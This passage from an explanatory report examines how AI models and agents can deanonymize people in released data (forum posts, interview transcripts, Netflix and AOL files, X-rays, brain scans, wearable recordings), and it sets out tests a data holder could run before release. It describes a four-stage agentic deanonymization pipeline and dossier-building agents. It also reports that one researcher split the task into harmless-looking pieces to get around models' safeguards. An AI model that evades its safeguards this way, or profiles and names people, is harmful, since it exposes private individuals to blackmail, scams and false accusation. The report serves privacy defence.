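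The results depended heavily on how much the user had written. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of the comments by people with no other activity in that forum over the past year, 13% for those with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69% for those with more than 500. The share also varied by forum, and was 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Fable 5.2 also identified who wrote 4% of the short stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and all of the stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

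AI companies don't reveal their training data, so Desai and colleagues had each model rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and for none written by people it rated 0. On Reddit, the ratings predicted successful identification better than the user's post count did. Someone releasing text can therefore find out which contributors are most exposed before testing any of it.

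A low rating doesn't guarantee safety, because the models did better when they had more time to reason. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 had little knowledge of, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. For accounts it had extensive knowledge of, its accuracy was about 90% at every setting.

A model is unlikely to recognise Member 4471's style, because she has published nothing. The centre's other members may include a novelist or a prolific commenter on a cycling forum, and their cards need a separate decision.

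### A test to run before release

To test what a model can infer from the comment cards, the centre needs true answers from a source other than the cards. It could ask 400 members for permission to use their cards and have them fill in a short survey. The survey should include facts that nobody expects the cards to reveal, such as income or religion, because the centre can detect an unexpected inference only if it has the true answers to check against. The centre already knows who wrote each card, so it doesn't need the survey to test whether a model can identify the writers.

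The centre should test the exact version it plans to publish, after any redaction. It also has to send the cards to the models without leaking them. Desai and colleagues sent only the text of each review, through paid services whose terms exclude customers' inputs from training. They also avoided personal accounts, because in an early trial one tool had quoted the account holder's email address while naming that person as the author. Running an open model on the centre's own computer avoids sending the cards to an outside service, but the model may be much weaker than the best commercial ones.

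If a model refuses to answer, the centre should not count the card as safe. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used a programming interface.

Every score should be compared with a baseline guess. Llama 3.3 scored 0.88 on gender for Zaman and Garimella's smaller group of 212 Indian volunteers, and 0.76 in their full study. But 174 of the 212 were men, so always answering "male" would have scored 0.74. The model beat the baseline by 0.14 in the smaller group and by 0.24 in the full study, so the smaller group's data revealed less about gender despite the higher score.

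For rare facts, the centre should also check how often the model's positive answers are correct, and compare that with the share of all members for whom the fact is true. Suppose 20 of the 400 members have had a joint replaced, and a model picks out 14 members, 10 of them correctly. It has wrongly picked 4 members and missed 10, so its overall accuracy is 96.5%, barely better than the 95% it would get by always answering "no". Yet 71% of the members it picked out have had the operation, compared with 5% of all members.

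Testing only one model can understate what AI can infer. If Daumé had tested only GPT-6.1 Sol, he would have put the share of identifiable reviews at 22%, less than half the share Fable 5.2 could identify. The centre should run the strongest models it can access at their highest reasoning settings and use the best result for each attribute, since an attacker will also choose the best tool. Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones, so the centre should choose the model on half of the sample and report that model's score on the other half.

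The models should give a confidence level with each answer, and the centre should check those levels against the truth. On its public datasets, including Reddit, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 17%. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who acted only on these answers would correctly name the writers of about 22 texts in 100 and rarely name the wrong person. DeepSeek's model was less accurate and more confident, and 5.1% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

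A model's stated confidence is useful for sorting its own answers, but a poor way to choose between models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how often 12 models invented facts about users. A separate judge tended to find more invented facts in the models that admitted to inventing fewer, although with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

Finally, the centre should report results by subgroup, at least by age, sex, first language and how much each member has published. Small groups need care, because a model that identifies nobody in a group may just not have had enough chances. If a test makes no correct identification among n people, the true rate could still be as high as

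> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 20 people the limit is 14%, and with the 59 older users in Zaman and Garimella's study it is 5%. To show that models can identify fewer than 1% of its members over seventy, the centre would have to test about 300 of them without a single correct answer.

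## Testing whether scattered clues lead to a name

A model working only from memory can't name member 4471, because her writing wasn't in its training data. An agent, a model that can use tools such as web search and decide what to look up next, has a better chance. It could work out from the detailed swimming file and her comment card that a 68-year-old woman in district 12 probably had an operation in May. If her walking club had posted a get-well message to a member with a new hip, the agent could find the message and attach the name in it to her record.

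### How clues become a name

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the attack into four stages:

- **Extract:** a model reads everything a person has posted and lists the facts that might distinguish them, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby.
- **Search:** a program compares this list with the lists for thousands of other people and keeps the most similar, perhaps 100.
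- **Reason:** a stronger model studies the shortlist and picks one person or nobody.
- **Calibrate:** the attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a chosen level.

Unlike the original Netflix attack, which needed data already arranged in columns, this one starts from ordinary prose. Both attacks look for the most similar record and check how far it stands out from the others.

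In their main test, the researchers tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They compared the full attack with a version that stopped after the search stage and with an adaptation of the Netflix method.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
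| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% exaggerates how much better language models are than older programs in general. The adapted method reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, so it ignored most of what people had written. The gain from 4.4% to 45.1% is a better comparison, because both versions started from the same summaries and only one had a model reason about the shortlist.

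In another test, an agent received a description of a Hacker News user and searched the open web for the person's name. It correctly named 226 of 338 users and wrongly named 25, a precision of 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

### Why these people were easy to find

To score such a test, researchers need to know who the anonymous people are, and finding out could harm those people. Lermen and colleagues avoided this by choosing 338 Hacker News users who weren't anonymous, because their biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model delete the users' names, personal web addresses, account names and software projects that would lead straight to the owner, but left in universities, home towns, hobbies and the names of colleagues. They then checked whether the agent could recover each user's identity.

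People who link an account to their CV have little reason to be careful about what they post there, so these profiles probably contained more clues than those of people who want to stay hidden. The agent did worse with people who had discussed their careers on Reddit, naming nine of 36, apparently because many of their posts were about generic software topics.

The researchers also tested the attack by splitting one person's posts into two halves and treating them as two accounts. When they split 5,000 Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves with a year's gap between them, the attack rejoined about a third of the pairs at 99% precision. When they split 9,781 people's posts between a general film forum and more specialised ones, it rejoined only 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned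 ten or more. Two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that somebody has deliberately kept apart.

Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would be lower for more careful people, but they expect the attack to make no more wrong guesses about them. Even if they are right, precision would fall. If the agent had correctly identified only a quarter as many of the 338 users as it did, and had still named 25 people wrongly, its precision would have been 69%.

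### Bigger crowds and missing people

On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

> recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the rate by about nine percentage points. The line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has tested the attack on that many candidates.

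In most of these tests the right answer was always among the candidates. A real attacker often searches for someone who isn't there, and any name the attack then produces is wrong. Precision depends on how often this happens:

> precision = πR / [πR + πW + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the share of targets who are among the candidates. R is the share of those targets whom the attack matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is how often it names somebody when the target is absent.

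Suppose R is 50% and both W and F are 5%. If every target is among the candidates, 91% of the names are right. That falls to 50% if one target in ten is among them, and to 9% if one in 100 is.

An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack could identify 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. That would require F to be about one in a million, but they measured F on only 5,000 absent users. A test of that size could find no false matches even if F were as high as 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than two in 100 of the names given would be right. The researchers warn that their estimate is unstable when matches are very rare.

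### The Anthropic interviews

One published dataset has already been tested this way. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted direct identifiers such as names, supervisors and publication titles, but left in descriptions of methods, equipment and who did what. The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project from idea to result, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail.

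Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used one model to find the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work and another, with web search, to look for the publications. Li split the job into harmless-looking tasks to get around the models' safeguards. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The model's confidence in its match was very high for seven transcripts. Li compared these transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author.

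Some interviewees had admitted doubts about their own skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the data down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to be anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

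Lermen and colleagues later ran their agent, without splitting up the task, on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers accepted nine of these identifications. In the other 22 cases, it refused or gave no name.

Neither count can be fully verified, because no public list shows who took part. The researchers judged each match by checking whether the transcript fitted the publication or the person's academic profile. Lermen and colleagues rejected two matches because they found contradictions, but a wrong match with no visible contradiction would have passed. Identifying a paper with five authors also doesn't show which of them gave the interview. The success rate also depends on which transcripts are counted, since nine people amount to 27% of the 33 tested but 7% of all 125.

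The seventh transcript in Li's study matters most to a forecaster. It seemed to describe a paper that was still under review, so Li could find only earlier work by mostly the same authors. Once the paper came out, matching it to the transcript would probably be easy. Anthropic could have foreseen this when it released the transcripts, because scientists usually publish the projects they describe.

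### Old files and new agents

Agents can also attack data released long before they existed. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took samples of 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix ratings and gave agents two film ratings for each target. Half the ratings were off by a star, and the dates were off by up to three weeks. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

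That version of the classical method allowed for date errors of only two weeks. When Ko and colleagues extended this to three weeks, it scored 60.2%. Another agent, running Claude 4.5, averaged 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%. The agents' advantage was convenience, because they worked from plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed a scoring rule for film ratings. Finding someone in a sample of 1,000 is also much easier than finding them among the 480,189 subscribers in the full file.

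Ko and colleagues then selected 40 search histories from the 2006 AOL release that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, excluding any in which people had searched for their own names. An agent with web access named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public records. Because the researchers had picked histories rich in clues, ten out of 40 is a poor guide to how many people could be identified in the whole file. But anyone with an agent can now identify some people whom it would have taken a determined reporter to identify twenty years ago. The agent had much less success with ordinary chatbot conversations, tracing one of 30 masked ChatGPT conversations to a named person.

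An honest user can also receive a name without asking for one. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of small tables with exactly one person in common and asked routine questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7% for Claude 4.5 and to zero for GPT-5, though both then completed somewhat fewer tasks. A university researcher who combined the swimming file with a local running club's results might accidentally learn who member 4471 is.

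### Starting from the name

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, giving an agent a volunteer's name and having it write a dossier. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online, including paid databases. This shows how cheaply an attacker can now gather auxiliary data about a particular person to combine with a released dataset.

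爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave three professional investigators and an AI agent 88 intrusive questions about seven volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per volunteer. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% for $70.

The test favoured the agent somewhat. The investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools, but they couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, according to SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026). The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. It is unknown whether they would have answered them with another twenty hours.

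The agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at around $100 each, and 89 of them read theirs in full and answered a survey. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median guess was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates, though most people have never compiled a dossier. Four in five found at least one fact that surprised them. One learned that the agent had inferred an affair from the dates of two relationships, and another that it had worked out a home address they were sure had never been online. Twenty-seven percent thought the contents could cause serious harm to them or people close to them.

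### Who becomes worth investigating

Information has "practical obscurity" when it is public but too much trouble to collect. In 1989 the US Supreme Court relied on this idea when it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record, even though the entries might be on file in various courthouses. Most people's privacy has also depended on how hard it is to collect public information about them.

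Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the cost. A rational attacker investigates someone if

> p × (g − e) > c

where p is the chance of success, g is the gain from knowing who the person is and what the data reveals, e is the cost of exploiting that knowledge, and c is the cost of the investigation.

Suppose that success is certain, exploitation is free, and the number of leisure centre members worth more than c dollars to a blackmailer is 11,000 divided by c. A handful of members would then be worth thousands of dollars, while most would be worth only a few dollars.

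| Cost per person | Comparable to | Members worth investigating | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | 30 hours of an investigator's time | 5 | $11,000 |
| $100 | An agent's dossier | 110 | $11,000 |
| $4 | One attempt to name a Hacker News user | 2,750 | $11,000 |

At the lowest price, the blackmailer's same budget covers more than a quarter of the membership. The number would rise faster if there were fewer valuable targets and more low-value ones. Nobody knows the real distribution, and the three prices buy different things, but in any case a lower price puts more members within reach. The swimmer used to be protected mainly because targeting her wasn't worth $2,200 to anyone.

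Exploiting people is getting cheaper too. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running romance scams in a simulated online environment. Frontier models' safety features held up, and very small models weren't capable enough, but mid-sized open models cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. If a scammer expects to take $120 from someone and the labour costs $110, it is worth spending up to $10 to find that person. Cutting the labour cost to $11 raises that limit to $109.

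An attacker can also spend unevenly, with a cheap search on everybody and an expensive one on the few who look promising. An average cost per member would therefore make an attack on the centre's file look less affordable than it is. (Future prices are a separate forecast.)

### People named by mistake

A wrong match can harm the person named. If an agent attached another woman's name to member 4471, an insurer might charge that woman for an operation she never had. She may not be a member of the centre, in which case she would have had no reason to follow its decisions about data, and the centre couldn't warn her.

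The attacker decides how many such mistakes to accept. On Hacker News, lowering precision from 99% to 90% raised the number of correct names per 100 targets from 45 to 54, and the number of wrong ones from about 0.5 to 6. A journalist who could be sued would probably insist on 99%, while a scammer, who loses almost nothing by writing to the wrong person, would choose 90% or lower.

Dossiers spread errors differently, by mixing them with facts. A reader who has confirmed several surprising facts is likely to believe the next statement. Of the volunteers who read their dossiers, 97% found at least one mistake. A close check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements false and about 2% impossible to settle, according to SecurityLab. At that rate, a dossier with 400 statements would contain about 12 false ones. One agent mistook a family's cat, which had a Facebook account, for a volunteer's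 sister. A more serious error was a claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm, 爱范儿 reports.

Cheap searches will probably make false matches more common. An investigator paid $2,200 usually has a particular person in mind and some reason to think the person can be found. Someone who searches for all 10,000 members will be looking for many people who have left no trace online, and any name the search returns for them will be wrong.

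### Running the test on a release

The leisure centre knows who every member is, so it can count right and wrong names exactly, which Li and Lermen could not do with the Anthropic interviews.

The centre needs members' permission for this test too. Running the model on its own computer isn't enough to keep their records private, because an agent puts details from the record into its search queries, which search companies and website owners may see. Volunteers may be less private than other members and easier to find, and the centre should say so when it reports the result.

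The centre should ask the agent for one name or none, and repeat the test with different auxiliary data, such as the open web alone and then the web plus a list of local residents. In some trials with the list, it should remove the volunteer's name and see how often the agent names someone else. It should also try candidate lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people to measure how quickly recall falls on its own data as the list grows, because the line fitted to Hacker News data may not apply to swimmers.

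As a baseline, the agent can try to name the same volunteers from only their sex and district. Any names it gets right that way didn't depend on the swimming record or the comment card.

Budget matters as much as the choice of model. Paleka's agent went from 55% to 78% with about four times the budget, so the centre should try at least a cheap search and an expensive one, and record the cost of each correct name. Afterwards it should delete the agent's notes, which will contain private facts about volunteers and strangers the agent considered.

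Suppose the agent names six of 100 volunteers correctly, names four wrongly and gives no name for the other 90. If the volunteers are typical, the same search on the whole file would correctly name about 600 of the 10,000 members. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be from about 300 to 1,200. The search would also produce about 400 wrong names, and at $4 a member it would cost $40,000.

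## Checking images, scans and sensor records for unnoticed signals

An agent that finds member 4471 through a get-well message follows clues that a patient reader could also follow. Images and sensor recordings are harder to check, because they can contain information that no expert has noticed. Suppose the leisure centre lends its swimmers wristbands that record pulse and movement, and wants to publish the recordings. Nobody at the centre can look at a pulse trace and list what it reveals. Several times in the past decade, a type of image turned out to contain information that specialists who worked with it every day had not noticed.

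Most of these studies report AUC (area under the curve). For a yes-or-no fact, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person for whom the fact is true than to a random person for whom it is false. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Sex from the retina and race from X-rays

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained models on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, aiming to estimate the risk of heart disease. The models could also predict traits that nobody had thought such photographs revealed. Among 12,026 British patients not used in training, they distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and smokers from non-smokers with an AUC of 0.71. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for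 always guessing the average age.

A small prediction error can make data seem to reveal more than it does. The models' estimates of body mass index were off by 3.3 points, but guessing the average for everyone was off by 3.6.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that radiologists widely believed it was almost impossible to identify a patient's race from a scan. But the paper's models, trained on chest X-rays from one collection, identified the self-reported race of patients in other collections with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Other models scored 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans.

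The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body mass index alone scored 0.55, patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together scored 0.65. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The models still worked on images that the researchers had filtered until the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The team never found out what the models were using, so a hospital would not know what to delete to remove the signal.

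An earlier paper, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, reported only a weak signal of race in 1,296 X-rays, with an AUC of 0.66 (uncertainty range 0.54 to 0.79). Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the score was low because Jabbour's team adapted a model trained on other hospitals' images. A hospital that relied on the 2020 figure would have concluded that its X-rays revealed little about race.

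### Recognising a chest or a face

AI can also match X-rays of the same person. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health published ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with numbers in place of names. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a model to classify whether two of these images came from the same patient. It matched 93% of pairs from the same patient and wrongly matched 2% of pairs from different patients. Another version matched 86% of same-patient pairs taken 12 years apart. The shape of the lungs and ribs seemed to influence the results most.

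A 2% error rate is too high for searching the whole collection, because comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 images would produce about 2,000 false matches. So the researchers trained another model to rank images by similarity. Its top-ranked image came from the right patient 99.6% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on CheXpert, a Stanford collection it was not trained on. Nearly all the patients in this test must have had another image in the collection, but a real target might not.

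To find a particular person's diagnoses in the public file, an attacker first needs an X-ray known to be of that person, perhaps from a stolen disc or a hospital leak. Even without a name, an attacker could combine what several collections record about the same patient.

Radiologists are much worse than the software at recognising patients from chest X-rays. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists read ten X-rays and, at least a day later, saw new images of six of the same patients mixed with X-rays of six strangers. They recognised half of the returning patients, but also wrongly identified a fifth of the strangers as patients they had seen before. The radiologists were relying on memory, whereas the software compared the images directly.

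An MRI scan of the head includes the face, which can be used to identify the person. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans and used Microsoft's commercial software to match photographs to them. The software ranked the right scan first for 70 volunteers (83%) and in the top five for 80. Software from 2008 had matched 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans. By 2021, Schwarz's group had reached 97% with 157 people, according to Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*. Microsoft has since restricted access to its service, but Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, still matched 58% to 59% of 182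 people with free software.

Many researchers delete the face before sharing a scan. The 2021 software matched only 3% to 10% of people after this was done, though the rate rose to as much as 38% when Schwarz's group replaced the missing face with an average one. In a simulation by Jwa and colleagues, that 38% fell to 8.6% with 6,500 candidates and 0.6% with 865,000, roughly the number of people aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area. The simulation used random numbers in place of faces, because no collection of matching scans and photographs is large enough. The lower rates would also do little to protect a volunteer whose neighbour knows that she took part in a particular study of 157 people. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* points out that someone who has another scan of her head might recognise her by the folds of her brain.

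In all these cases, researchers or the public already had comparable data when someone showed what it contained.

| Signal | Comparable data already shared | First shown | What people could see before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and age in retinal photographs | 2015, about 88,000 images for a contest | 2017 | Nobody thought these facts were measurable there |
| Race in chest X-rays | 2019, two large collections | 2021 | Radiologists thought it almost impossible |
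| The same patient in two chest X-rays | 2017, ChestX-ray14 | 2021 | Radiologists tested later recognised about half, with many false alarms |
| A face in a brain scan | mid-2000s, with approved researchers | 2019, at 83% | Anyone could see a face, and 40% of people tested matched faces to photographs better than chance |

*Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4* reports that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, the source of the brain scans in the table, approved face removal only for its fourth phase. Someone who followed face recognition in 2008 could have forecast that such scans would become identifiable. There was no similar trend to follow for inferring race from X-rays, because almost nobody was trying to do it.

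### Sleep, heartbeats and ordinary photographs

Researchers have gone from testing one fact at a time to testing hundreds. In January 2026, Rahul Thapa, James Zou and colleagues described SleepFM, a model trained on about 585,000 hours of overnight recordings of brain waves, heartbeat, breathing and movement. They tested it on more than 1,000 categories of disease in patients' later health records. From a single night's recording, it predicted 130 of them with a score of at least 0.75, including dementia at 0.85. The score is similar to AUC but measures how well the model ranks patients by who will fall ill first. Some of the 0.85 reflects age, since older people are more likely to develop dementia. After further training, the model also made predictions from recordings another study collected in the 1990s.

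In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues reported a model that used a few seconds of a standard heart tracing to identify a patient's sex 90% of the time and estimate age to within about seven years. By then, researchers had been putting heart tracings online for two decades.

Even coarse summaries of data from wearable devices can reveal a lot. In 2025 a team at Apple trained a model on hourly figures, such as step counts and walking speed, from about 162,000 people. Combined with pulse readings, these figures revealed pregnancy with an AUC of 0.92. The wearer's identity may be just as exposed. A 2023 review by Lucy Chikwetu and colleagues found that studies typically recognised 86% to 100% of wearers from their recordings, sometimes within seconds. An attacker needs an earlier recording of the same person, which the leisure centre would supply if it published a new file every year with the same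 codes.

Keen players of location-guessing games could already place an ordinary photograph by its road markings, soil and plants. In 2023 Stanford students built PIGEON, a program that placed more than 40% of Street View images within 25 kilometres of their true location. Li and colleagues cite a result in which models' errors were up to 21 times smaller than people's. General-purpose chatbots can now do this too. In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tested OpenAI's o3 on several of his own pictures, chosen to be hard. It correctly placed a bare plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico and a rocky slope in Nepal, but failed on a student's bedroom. Models have improved considerably since then, so anyone releasing photographs in 2026 should assume that an outdoor picture reveals roughly where it was taken, and test whether indoor ones do too.

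### Two disputed claims

Some reports of hidden signals have claimed too much. In 2017 Christoph Lippert and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 1,061 people and claimed they could identify people by using DNA to predict their face, voice, height, skin colour and other traits. When they tried to match ten people to their ten genomes, they got more than eight right in an ethnically mixed group, but only five when all ten people were African American or all were European.

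The geneticist Yaniv Erlich objected that a simple procedure using age, sex and ethnicity would do about as well. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose two sexes, three ancestries and five age bands divide people into 30 equally common categories. By Rocher and colleagues' correctness formula, those three details would correctly match 86% of people in groups of ten. If all ten shared an ancestry, the figure would be 65%, and in a mixed town of 10,000 it would be 0.3%.

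Lippert's team replied that the comparison was misleading, because Erlich's procedure started with these details while theirs had to work them out from DNA. That is a fair point about privacy, since a genome does disclose sex and ancestry. But it doesn't show that the predicted faces added much beyond that, and identifying one person in a town would require such finer detail.

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a model could infer sexual orientation from photographs on a US dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, it picked the gay man 81% of the time, and the equivalent figure for women was 71%. People judging the same photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. With five photographs of each man, the model reached 91%. In a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 men it ranked as most likely to be gay included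 47 who were, and the top ten included nine.

Wang and Kosinski linked the result to a theory that hormones before birth shape the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell answered that the model could have relied on make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that they could pick the lesbian woman from a pair 70% of the time using seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a woman wears eyeshadow.

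Wang and Kosinski replied that they had listed grooming among the cues from the start, that the outline of the face also worked as a cue by itself, and that the threat to privacy is the same whatever the cue. A year later John Leuner repeated the work with other dating photographs. His models did not depend on make-up or head pose, but they still scored 63% for men and 72% for women on heavily blurred pictures. Blurring hides the shape of a nose or jaw, so some of the signal probably comes from colour and lighting.

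Wang and Kosinski are right that the cause hardly matters to someone about to release dating photographs, but it matters a great deal to someone releasing passport photographs. Everyone in a passport photograph faces the camera with a neutral expression, so a model that depends on styling and camera angle could fail.

### Checks to run before release

A study of health insurance shows how a data holder can test for a hidden signal. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an X-ray reveals if an American patient has public or private insurance, a rough guide to income. Jabbour's team had already scored 0.70 at predicting insurance type, but their model focused on the edges of bones and joints. This suggested it was estimating age, which is linked to insurance because most Americans get public insurance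 at 65. Chen and colleagues therefore used only X-rays that showed no disease, from patients under 65, and their best model still scored 0.70.

The best program that used only age, sex and race to predict insurance type scored 0.59, so the image added about 0.11. Models retrained on randomly assigned insurance types scored about 0.5, as expected when there is nothing to find. The signal is too weak to infer much from about any one patient, but an insurer or lender sorting thousands of people could still profit from it.

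Testing a model on data from another site shows who could use a signal. An attacker needs examples with known answers to train a model. If a model trained on another site's records works on the released file, anyone with such records can attack it. Otherwise, the attacker needs known answers for people at the hospital the file came from. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models could estimate age and sex from heart ultrasounds at other institutions, but their predictions of race did not carry over well. Chen and colleagues trained separate models for a Boston hospital and a Californian one, so their results don't show whether both models found the same signal.

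Models can also succeed by using irrelevant patterns. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a model to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (0.73). Knees don't show either habit, so the model used shortcuts, such as differences between clinics and their X-ray machines. When the researchers blocked one shortcut, the model learned another, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*.

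A doctor should ignore such a result, but a data holder can't, because a shortcut in a published image can disclose a fact as effectively as a biological sign would. The holder should check whether the rest of the file already contains the same information. If the file names each patient's clinic, and the clinic predicts beer drinking as well as the X-ray does, the X-ray adds no information about drinking. If the holder deliberately left the clinic out, the result shows that the images reveal it.

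The holder can remove a suspected shortcut by covering part of the image, or by comparing only people from the same clinic, and then training the model again. If the score falls to the baseline, the holder knows what to delete. If it doesn't, the signal may be spread across the image. When Chen and colleagues blacked out any one ninth of the X-ray, the score barely changed. Masking can also miss a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking exposed strong shortcuts in chest X-rays, but scores on eye photographs used to detect glaucoma did not reveal any.

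These checks only work for signals the holder already suspects. To look for others, the holder can train one general model on the data and try to predict every available label with it. For the wristbands, the labels could include age, sex and membership rate, along with volunteers' answers about illness, medication, pregnancy, income and religion. The centre should also include some trivial labels, such as the wristband's serial number. If a model can tell the wristbands apart, and staff lend certain ones to the over-sixties class, it can use the wristband's identity to infer the wearer's age.

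The code that links a member's recordings should also count as a label. The centre can test whether a model can match each person's recordings from different months, as Packhäuser and colleagues did with X-rays. If the centre plans to publish embeddings (lists of numbers that a model condenses each recording into) instead of the recordings, it should run the same search on the embeddings. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that researchers have recovered demographic details from embeddings of medical images.

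Testing many labels will produce false alarms. With 40 labels and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look predictable by chance, so the centre should confirm each finding on members it had set aside. It should be more cautious about accepting reassuring results. Jabbour's score of 0.66 for predicting race came from a small set of X-rays, and larger sets later gave scores above 0.9.

### Facts without labels

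This search can only find facts that somebody has recorded about the people in the data. The centre can't test whether pulse traces reveal a disease that doctors haven't yet described, or a trait that nobody considers sensitive in 2026.

Some labels don't exist yet because the events haven't happened. If someone whose sleep was recorded in 1999 developed dementia in 2015, nobody could have tested the recording for early signs of it before then. The same applies to routine chest X-rays, where a model found signs of type 2 diabetes risk, often years ahead, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *AI model enables earlier detection of diabetes through chest X-rays*. A data holder can partly solve this by searching an older collection of the same kind, from people whose later illnesses are now on record. The leisure centre has no such collection, but a university with twenty-year-old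 pulse recordings might.

Other labels are missing because nobody asked for them. Radiologists had graded damage in knee X-rays for decades. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes how researchers found that these images also predict how much pain patients feel, a finding that required patients' own reports of pain.

The centre can roughly estimate how much its known labels leave unexplained by repeating the matching test among members who share all of them, such as women of 68 who take the same medication and swim equally often. If a model can still tell their recordings apart months later, the traces contain something lasting about each woman that the labels don't capture. It may be only the shape of her wrist, but the centre would be publishing it without knowing what it was.

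## Projecting what later models will infer

Tests with current models show what an analyst could learn from a file today. Someone who has to protect people for ten years also needs an estimate, with a range, of what the models of 2028 or 2031 will be able to infer.

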